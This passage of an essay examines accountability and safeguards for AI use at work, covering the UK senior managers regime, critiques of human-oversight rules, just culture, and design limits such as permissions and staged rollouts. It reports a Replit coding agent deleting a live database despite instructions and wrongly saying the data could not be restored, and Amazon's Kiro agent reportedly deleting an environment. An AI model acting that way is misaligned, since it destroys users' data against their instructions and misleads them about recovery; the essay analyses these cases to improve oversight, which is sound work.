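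### Accountability at the top

Since 2016, the United Kingdom has applied a stricter form of personal accountability in finance, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It grew out of the financial crisis, after which regulators found it hard to show who at a bank had been responsible for what. Firms must now give important responsibilities to named senior people, whom the regulators approve, and write those responsibilities down in advance. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, the regulators can take action against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules.

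This differs from threatening the clerk in two ways. The manager held accountable can delay a project, hire more staff or reject a supplier. He can also avoid a penalty for a failure by showing that he acted reasonably. This is a negligence rule, like firing clerks only for skipping a required check.

One case under the regime concerns software, although not AI. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform. The platform failed immediately, and many customers could not use their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's regulatory arm, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the platform's supplier properly. Among other failings, he had relied on the supplier's assurances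 that it was ready without obtaining enough evidence. The manager of the benefits office would make much the same mistake by accepting a developer's accuracy figures without testing the software on the office's own letters.

It is harder to say whether the regime has made finance safer. The Bank of England says in *PS12/26* (2026) that the regime is "widely regarded" as having improved the safety and soundness of firms, but the Bank helps to run it. The PRA's 2020 evaluation relied heavily on the opinions of firms and senior managers. Most thought the regime had improved behaviour, but people may hesitate to tell their regulator otherwise. The regime also arrived alongside other reforms, such as tougher capital requirements, and no comparable group of British banks operated without it. Penalties against individual senior managers have been rare, which could mean the threat works or that managers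 have little to fear.

The regime does take a lot of effort. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* supports the regulators' aim of halving the burden while keeping individual accountability robust. Nobody seems eager to abandon the principle. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, set up the Mills Review in January 2026 to consider AI in retail finance. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the senior managers regime will stay as it is, although the law firm expects clarification on autonomous AI. The software company Curvestone reports that no firm consulted for the review wanted to change the accountability model.

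Some firms object that it is unfair to make senior managers answer for AI they don't fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA considers it reasonable to expect a certain level of understanding. The FCA has the better argument, because a manager doesn't need to follow a model's internal calculations to know its error rate, the cases it handles badly and who can turn it off. If he can't find these things out, he can decide not to use the model, whereas the clerk would lose his job for refusing to use it.

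### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms as long as a person makes or reviews the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials can override an algorithm, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people are generally poor at catching an algorithm's errors and often override it for bad reasons.

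His second, more original criticism is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it is worse than useless, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. An agency can praise the algorithm as more accurate and objective than its staff, then answer criticism by pointing out that staff make the final decisions. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people complained.

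He also describes the aftermath of a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police had relied on a false match from facial recognition software. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief called the investigation sloppy and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, though he had also said that the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to give the department such an unreliable tool. Green wants to hold the chief and the companies accountable for that choice.

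Green's reading of another case is less convincing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, provided that the estimate didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the estimate. Green argues that there is no reason to use the estimate if it can't change a sentence, and that the court's reassurance is empty if it can. But a judge can give evidence some weight without letting it determine the sentence. Green is more convincing when he says that judges may not notice how much weight they are giving the estimate, so the court's condition is very difficult to enforce.

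He proposes that agencies justify their systems before using them. An agency would explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be unacceptable however accurate the software. For the rest, suitability would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to show by experiment that the oversight worked, perhaps with members of the public first and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in a similar way. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring the results.

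For the benefits office, this would mean separating letters about rule-based payments from letters about discretionary ones. Fixed rules determine most payments, so a well-tested system could do most of the work, and Green warns that too much human involvement in such decisions can make them worse. A discretionary payment to a family in unusual hardship needs a person's judgment. The office would also have to measure how many wrong drafts its clerks catch before claiming that they make the system safe.

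### The MABA-MABA trap

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the mistake behind many oversight rules. A lawmaker who worries that an algorithm can't handle unusual circumstances adds a person, who can, and expects to get the strengths of both. This follows the way engineers used to divide work, by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). The paper calls this a trap because combining people and machines creates new problems. The person may slow the machine down without improving its decisions, or the machine may work too fast for the person to understand any individual case.

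One of their examples is the 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain put it into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and allowed different stations to take control of the steering without the crew realising. The indicator showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on other destroyers.

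Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to decide what they want the person to do. They identify nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, explaining decisions, treating people with dignity, slowing the process down, and keeping a job. Taking responsibility is a separate role from correcting errors, and a person can be suited to one but not the other. The manager of the benefits office confuses the two when he concludes that the clerk can catch mistakes because the clerk can take the blame for them.

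They do accept that a reviewer can fairly be held responsible if she has what she needs to make the final decision herself, like a doctor who treats a program's recommendation as one piece of information among several. Otherwise she is what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", there to soak up the legal and moral consequences.

They recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system. For example, a government that wanted people to check facial recognition matches could set a minimum accuracy for the software, buy only software tested for successful human intervention, train the reviewers and audit the results. It might also consider how much job security reviewers should have, including if they become whistleblowers. Job security is nearly the opposite of "we can fire them", but a reviewer who can safely say that the system doesn't work may be more useful than one afraid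 of losing her job.

Crootof and colleagues complained that the 2021 draft of the AI Act required developers to build systems that people could oversee but required deployers only to follow the instructions, so nobody was responsible for the whole. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this through the duties it places on deployers. But responsibility is still divided between developer and deployer, so each may assume that the other has made the oversight work.

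### How strong are the objections?

Defenders of human oversight can cite one of the critics' own examples, MIDAS, a system Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 per cent of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not explain the whole gap, but a difference of 490 false accusations per 1,000 is a good reason not to call human oversight worthless.

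It would be just as strange to tell the 440 that the system was acceptable because somebody had checked. After a lawsuit, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. Given these figures, Green would surely, and rightly, have asked why the state was still using the system to accuse people of fraud.

Another reply is that Green's demand for proof could keep a worse process in place. If clerks working alone get 8 per cent of letters wrong and clerks using the software get 3 per cent wrong, every month the office spends on experiments and public hearings costs applicants money. Green says an agency that rejects an algorithm can make other reforms instead, but those take time too. The office should probably have to show that clerks using the software do better than its current arrangement, not that they meet an ideal standard. A small trial, with an easy way to appeal, could provide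 the evidence without exposing everybody to the risk.

Moving accountability from individuals to institutions also risks what political theorists call the problem of many hands. When dozens of people contribute to a decision, each can truthfully say that it wasn't really theirs. An agency may publish a careful report, win public approval and apologise for its failures, while nobody inside has a personal reason to prevent the next one. Green also admits that getting the public to take part in such reviews is still difficult. One answer to the problem of many hands is the senior managers regime, which makes particular people answer for parts of the institution. Green's proposal would be stronger if a named senior official had to sign the agency's report and defend it later.

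These critics object mostly to who is held accountable, not to accountability itself. Green wants agency leaders and vendors to answer for the systems they choose. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes the same argument about technology companies, whose content moderators judge only the posts an algorithm sends them and must match each one to a policy on a set list. He wants to hold accountable the executives and technologists who run the system and design the review. None of these critics would let Air Canada blame its chatbot. They would also agree with the manager that somebody must answer for a wrong letter, but they would start with the person who set the target of 300 a day.

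One of Green's objections would apply even if the right people were held accountable. He argues that better oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because critics could no longer complain about its errors. Suppose the benefits office used software to search applicants' private messages for signs of undeclared income. The software might be accurate, the clerks might catch its few mistakes, and a senior official might take full responsibility for the results. Someone who thinks the state should not read those messages would still want the office to stop.

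## Does designing the work around an AI system's known limits do better?

Pavel and other critics of the "we can fire them" argument want organisations to find out what an AI system gets wrong and design the work around those errors. The idea is older than AI, as safety researchers worked on the same problem in hospitals, aircraft hangars and power stations, where one tired person's mistake could kill somebody.

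### Blaming people and fixing systems

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason contrasts two ways of responding to mistakes. Under the person approach, managers blame forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and respond with frightening posters, extra procedures, retraining and discipline. Under the system approach, they expect people to make mistakes and ask why the organisation's defences didn't stop this one.

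Reason admits that blaming a person is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and that it suits managers to treat the person's mistake as unconnected to their own decisions. But the same circumstances tend to provoke the same error in different people, so a sacked clerk's replacement is likely to repeat it. Reason also cites a finding that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. Benefits offices may differ from aircraft maintenance, but if the figure for clerks were similar, the manager's threat would be aimed at a small minority of their errors.

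In Reason's account, accidents usually combine an active failure, such as approving a bad letter, with latent conditions that designers and managers created earlier. At the benefits office, the latent conditions would include the target of 300 letters a day and a screen that doesn't show the payslip. Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up.

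Suppose the office adds a program that recalculates every payment and catches 80 per cent of the bad letters. A clerk's 300 daily letters include 15 bad ones, so three get past the program. If the clerk still catches two thirds of the bad letters he sees, one goes out instead of five. If he relaxes because a program has already checked the amounts, and catches only a third, two go out. If the program's author misunderstood the rule on part-time wages in the same way as the clerk, all three might go out.

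W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, gave factories similar advice. In his 14 points for managers, which the Deming Institute publishes, he told them to build quality into the product so that they didn't depend on inspecting every item, to drive out fear and to abolish quotas. He also opposed slogans demanding zero defects, because most causes of poor quality lie in the system, beyond the workers' power. Building quality in is harder for an office that rents its software and can't rebuild the model, but the office can still choose which letters the software drafts, what records it works from and what happens to the drafts.

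Software companies apply the same thinking to outages. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the reviews that its engineers write after a serious failure. The engineers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then list the causes and the changes that would prevent a repeat. Google reasons that people who fear punishment won't report problems, which is the risk at the benefits office. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described how his software release had taken down a critical service. He had reversed it immediately, so the outage lasted only four minutes. He received two bonuses from colleagues and a big round of applause.

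Google says this culture has led to fewer outages, but gives no figures. Reason's examples of success, which include air traffic control and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, are also weak evidence. Researchers chose these organisations because they had few accidents, and the habits observed there may not be why they were safe. The argument about reporting is stronger, since an office can't fix a fault it doesn't know about.

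### What just culture still punishes

Some people in health care worried that this approach would leave nobody responsible. *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety* describes how critics came to see blaming only the system as misguided and risky, and called for both individuals and systems to be accountable. Just culture is an attempt to do this, and it still allows employers to fire people.

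ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* distinguishes three kinds of behaviour in hospitals, each of which calls for a different response. An honest error is unintended, such as reading £618 as £681. The manager should console the clerk who makes it and redesign the screen so that the two amounts appear side by side. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person no longer notices. A clerk may have stopped opening payslips because he has opened hundreds without finding a problem and has 300 letters to approve. His manager should explain the risk and remove the reason for the shortcut, which is probably the target. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If the clerk writes a script that approves every letter, knowing that some families may lose their rent money, the office can fire him.

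David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into health care, says managers should judge people by the risks they choose to take, not the results. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he argues that a reckless person should face the same action whether or not anyone was harmed. The office would therefore fire the clerk with the script even if every letter was correct, and keep a careful clerk whose one mistake got a family evicted. A manager who fires people only when a bad letter comes to light would keep the clerk with the script and fire the careful one.

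It can be hard to distinguish a shortcut from recklessness. Marx's example is a doctor who washes his hands between patients about half as often as he should. Outsiders might call this reckless, but many hospitals have come to tolerate it. Marx says a hospital can declare that skipping a particular check is reckless, but staff won't take this seriously if the hospital does nothing when they skip it. ECRI complains that many organisations abuse the distinction by treating every knowing breach of a rule as reckless, even when everybody breaks it because the system makes it hard to follow.

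### Why AI mistakes get past ordinary checks

Organisations have many checks for human mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because people slip up after too long at the same task, and hospitals count surgical instruments so that none are left inside the patient. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that such checks work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. People go wrong at the edge of what they know, and often realise that they don't know the answer. Their mistakes come in clusters and become more common when they are tired. Language models, by contrast, make mistakes at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they are wrong.

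It could be a mistake to check an AI system's drafts the way a supervisor might check a new clerk's work, by reading the difficult letters first and relaxing if those are good. An AI draft might get a complicated income calculation right and then give the wrong deadline for an appeal, a mistake few clerks would make. Schneier and Sanders warn that a model that can explain what makes a product profitable may still make errors about what money is.

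One suggestion is to ask a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combine the answers. This can help only if the answers vary, but one of the Gemini models in the threat experiments gave effectively the same answers in all ten runs. Developers could also train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising incomprehensible ones more heavily.

Schneier and Sanders probably exaggerate how random AI errors are. They themselves mention patterns, such as some models overlooking facts in the middle of long documents. If the errors were completely random, there would be few known limits to design around. But some safeguards don't require anyone to predict where an error will appear. A program that checks the appeal deadline in every letter will catch a wrong one even if no human would have thought to look.

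### Choosing tasks and limiting damage

One safeguard is to keep the software away from tasks where its mistakes would be expensive. bdtechtalks, in *The human bottleneck and accountability*, recommends asking how much error each use can tolerate. Someone who orders five cheap AI-written articles can throw four away, whereas a company's code has to be secure and comply with regulations. The error rate alone doesn't settle the question:

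expected harm = number of letters × error rate × harm per error.

Suppose the office sends 4,000 letters a month confirming changes of address, the software gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and each mistake costs the applicant £1. The expected harm is £200. The office also sends 100 letters a month ending somebody's housing support. If the software gets only 1 per cent of these wrong but each mistake costs £2,000, the expected harm is £2,000. The office should start by using the software for the address letters, even though it is five times more likely to get one wrong. But this method relies on somebody estimating the harm in advance, and a letter that seems trivial could matter a great deal.

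The office can also limit what the software can change. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends letting a model propose actions but having something outside the model authorise them, with stricter requirements for riskier actions. The benefits software might correct a postcode without approval, but need a clerk to confirm any change to a payment and an independent calculation before stopping one. If the software can't write to the payments database, it can't delete it, whether through a bug, a misunderstanding or a malicious instruction hidden in an applicant's document. But these limits don't prevent the software from putting a wrong amount in a letter it is allowed to draft.

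Some mistakes do little harm if the office can undo them in time. It could hold every letter for a day before posting it, and try a new version of the software at one desk before giving it to all 20. If the new version misapplies the rule on part-time wages, about six letters will be wrong on the first day instead of 120. But a fault that affects one letter in 1,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing among the first 300, and somebody would still have to notice it. An applicant might not complain for weeks, by which time every desk would have the new version. If she has already given up her flat because of the letter, the office can't undo the harm.

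### What Replit and Amazon changed

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand companies and executives. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he later did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He said it was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing any code.

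Lemkin's instruction was only text in a prompt, so the agent could fail to follow it. If the development and live databases are separate, an agent that makes the same mistake during development destroys only a test copy. Separation doesn't help a user who then approves a bad change to the live application. The agent also gave a wrong answer about restoring the data, which is a good reason to test backups before an emergency.

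At Amazon, an approval rule reportedly did not apply when it was needed. The Financial Times, as relayed by GeekWire, reported a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud systems in mid-December 2025. Its sources said engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to Gizmodo, but this time it reportedly had the same unusually broad permissions as the engineer it was working with.

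Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption. It blames a user's mistake in setting the access controls, which it says could have happened with any tool, and describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. But it responded by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Whether or not AI was at fault, better permissions could have prevented the interruption.

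Reports of another rule, at Amazon in March 2026, are disputed. The company's shopping site had had four serious failures in a week, including one that locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, during which engineers would need two reviews before releasing a change.

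Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, contrasts its denials with internal documents obtained by CNBC, where a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The two-review rule might be compatible with the denial if it applied to all changes, with or without AI. The sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes remains unconfirmed.

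Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is right, requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-written code would not have prevented the incident, but correcting the wiki might have. The requirement would also give senior engineers more to review at a company that, Roytburg reports, had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers since October.

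### A program that checks quotations

A program can check some kinds of output against a source more reliably than a person can. Suppose a newsroom runs every draft through a program that finds each passage in quotation marks and opens the source cited for it. The program searches the source for the exact words, ignoring differences in spacing, capital letters and the style of quotation marks. If it finds them, it shows the editor the paragraph they came from. Otherwise, it blocks the article until somebody has dealt with the quotation. The program must fetch the source itself instead of asking a language model for a copy, because the model may invent one, as ChatGPT did for the lawyers in *Mata*.

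A reporter might use an AI tool to help write an article about this statement from a council's chief executive: "We do not expect to close the Mill Road office before spring. No staff will lose their jobs this year."

| What the draft contains | Result | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Mill Road has failed local people" | Blocked | The quotation is invented |
| "We do not expect to close the Mill Road office before summer" | Blocked | One word has changed |
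| "We don't expect to close the Mill Road office before spring" | Blocked | Only a harmless contraction |
| "No staff will lose their jobs" | Passes | It leaves out "this year" |
| "No staff will lose their jobs this year", attributed to the mayor | Passes | It names the wrong speaker |
| A sentence saying that the council will never close the office | Not checked | The claim is invented but has no quotation marks |

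This program would have stopped the false quotations at Ars Technica, even though the reporter was ill and in a hurry. It would also block a quotation from an invented court case, because there would be no source to open. But it would not have stopped the lawyer who removed the quotation marks from his brief and kept the inaccurate account of the cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls a similar problem "legitimacy laundering", in which a genuine document makes a claim look well supported when the cited passage doesn't justify it. It recommends showing readers the exact passage, which helps only if they compare it with the claim.

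Suppose the newsroom checks 1,000 quotations a month, of which 30 are invented or altered and ten are genuine but misleading or attributed to the wrong person. The program blocks all 30, along with 20 acceptable quotations that differ trivially from the source. An editor then examines 50 quotations instead of 1,000, which at a minute each takes 50 minutes rather than nearly 17 hours. The ten misleading or misattributed quotations still get through unless she uses some of the time saved to read the surrounding paragraphs. The program could make her less likely to do so, just as the breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had not flagged.

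The benefits office could use a similar program to compare the income in each letter with the payslip and recalculate the payment. With an accurate digital record, it could catch nearly all swapped digits, some of which people missed in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. It could also catch misapplied rules, which those people usually missed, but somebody would first have to code each rule correctly.

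There is little direct evidence on how well such checks work in practice. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the code did not obviously get worse as automated review spread, which is mildly encouraging. But reviewing code is much harder than matching quotations, and the study was not designed to measure how many errors the automated reviewers caught.

### Helping the clerk to check

For letters that need judgement, the office could ask the clerk to decide before he sees the software's answer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, gives a reason to try this. He reports that in his own research, people relied more over time on systems that simply supplied answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious mistakes. His essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

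In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists worked differently when they recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's. Radiologists who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first may protect the clerk from the software's mistakes but make him less willing to question his own. It did not slow the radiologists, but it would probably slow the clerk, who would have to work out a payment that he now only checks. The office should perhaps reserve this method for letters where a missed error would do the most harm.

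Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explaining an AI's answer reduces overreliance only under certain conditions, such as when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. A highlighted line on the payslip would therefore probably help the clerk more than three paragraphs about how the software reached its answer.

The office also needs to know whether any of this works. The planted errors that Yin and colleagues proposed would help it find out, even without bonuses. If one letter in 50 contains a planted error, a clerk who reads 300 a day will see 120 of them in 20 working days. If he catches 80, his detection rate is about 67 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. The office can also see whether he misses wrong amounts or misapplied rules, and warn him about the kind he misses. The experiment by Kupfer and colleagues suggests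 that this would improve his checking more than telling him that he is responsible.

Planted errors may also keep the clerk alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Airports already insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test and train their screeners. Reading letters is a different task from searching images. A clerk who keeps finding planted errors may also become too quick to reject good drafts, so the office would have to measure that too. And it can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

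### New faults and neglected safeguards

Every new model may bring unexpected faults. The office could test a new version on 1,000 old letters, but even a perfect result would show only that the error rate is probably below about three in 1,000, which at 6,000 letters a day could still mean up to 18 bad letters daily. The old letters may also not reveal new kinds of mistakes. Even a fault that seems to have gone away can return, as ChatGPT's invented legal citations did with GPT-5.1.

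A list of the software's typical mistakes may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. A locked database still works after the change, because it doesn't depend on knowing what the software will do wrong. Holding the letters for a day also still helps, if somebody uses the day to look for problems. The office should therefore rely most on limits like these when it knows least about a new version, and put more effort into specific checks as it learns which mistakes the software makes.

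Safeguards also take time, and people find ways around them. ECRI describes experienced pharmacists who rush past drug-interaction warnings and scan one container's barcode several times instead of scanning each container. They save time immediately, while any harm is uncertain and comes later. Colleagues may even admire their speed. In the newsroom, 20 of the program's 50 blocks would be false alarms, so a reporter on deadline might soon learn to override every block without reading it. The newsroom could make the program accept closer paraphrases, but this would also let some altered quotations through.

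Somebody therefore has to be responsible for keeping the safeguards working. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must assign oversight deliberately and often divide it among several people. In their example of an AI tool for detecting bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's performance. The benefits office would need someone to test new versions, monitor how often clerks override the checks, and stop the software if necessary. If benefit rates rise in April and nobody updates the program that recalculates payments, it will block correct letters and pass wrong ones.

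The office can judge this work more easily than a clerk's attention, because it can see whether the official responsible updated the rates on time. If she forgot, under just culture her manager would console her and make the program stop automatically when its rates expire. If she knew the rates were out of date and families would be underpaid, but left the program running to meet the office's target, she could fairly lose her job.
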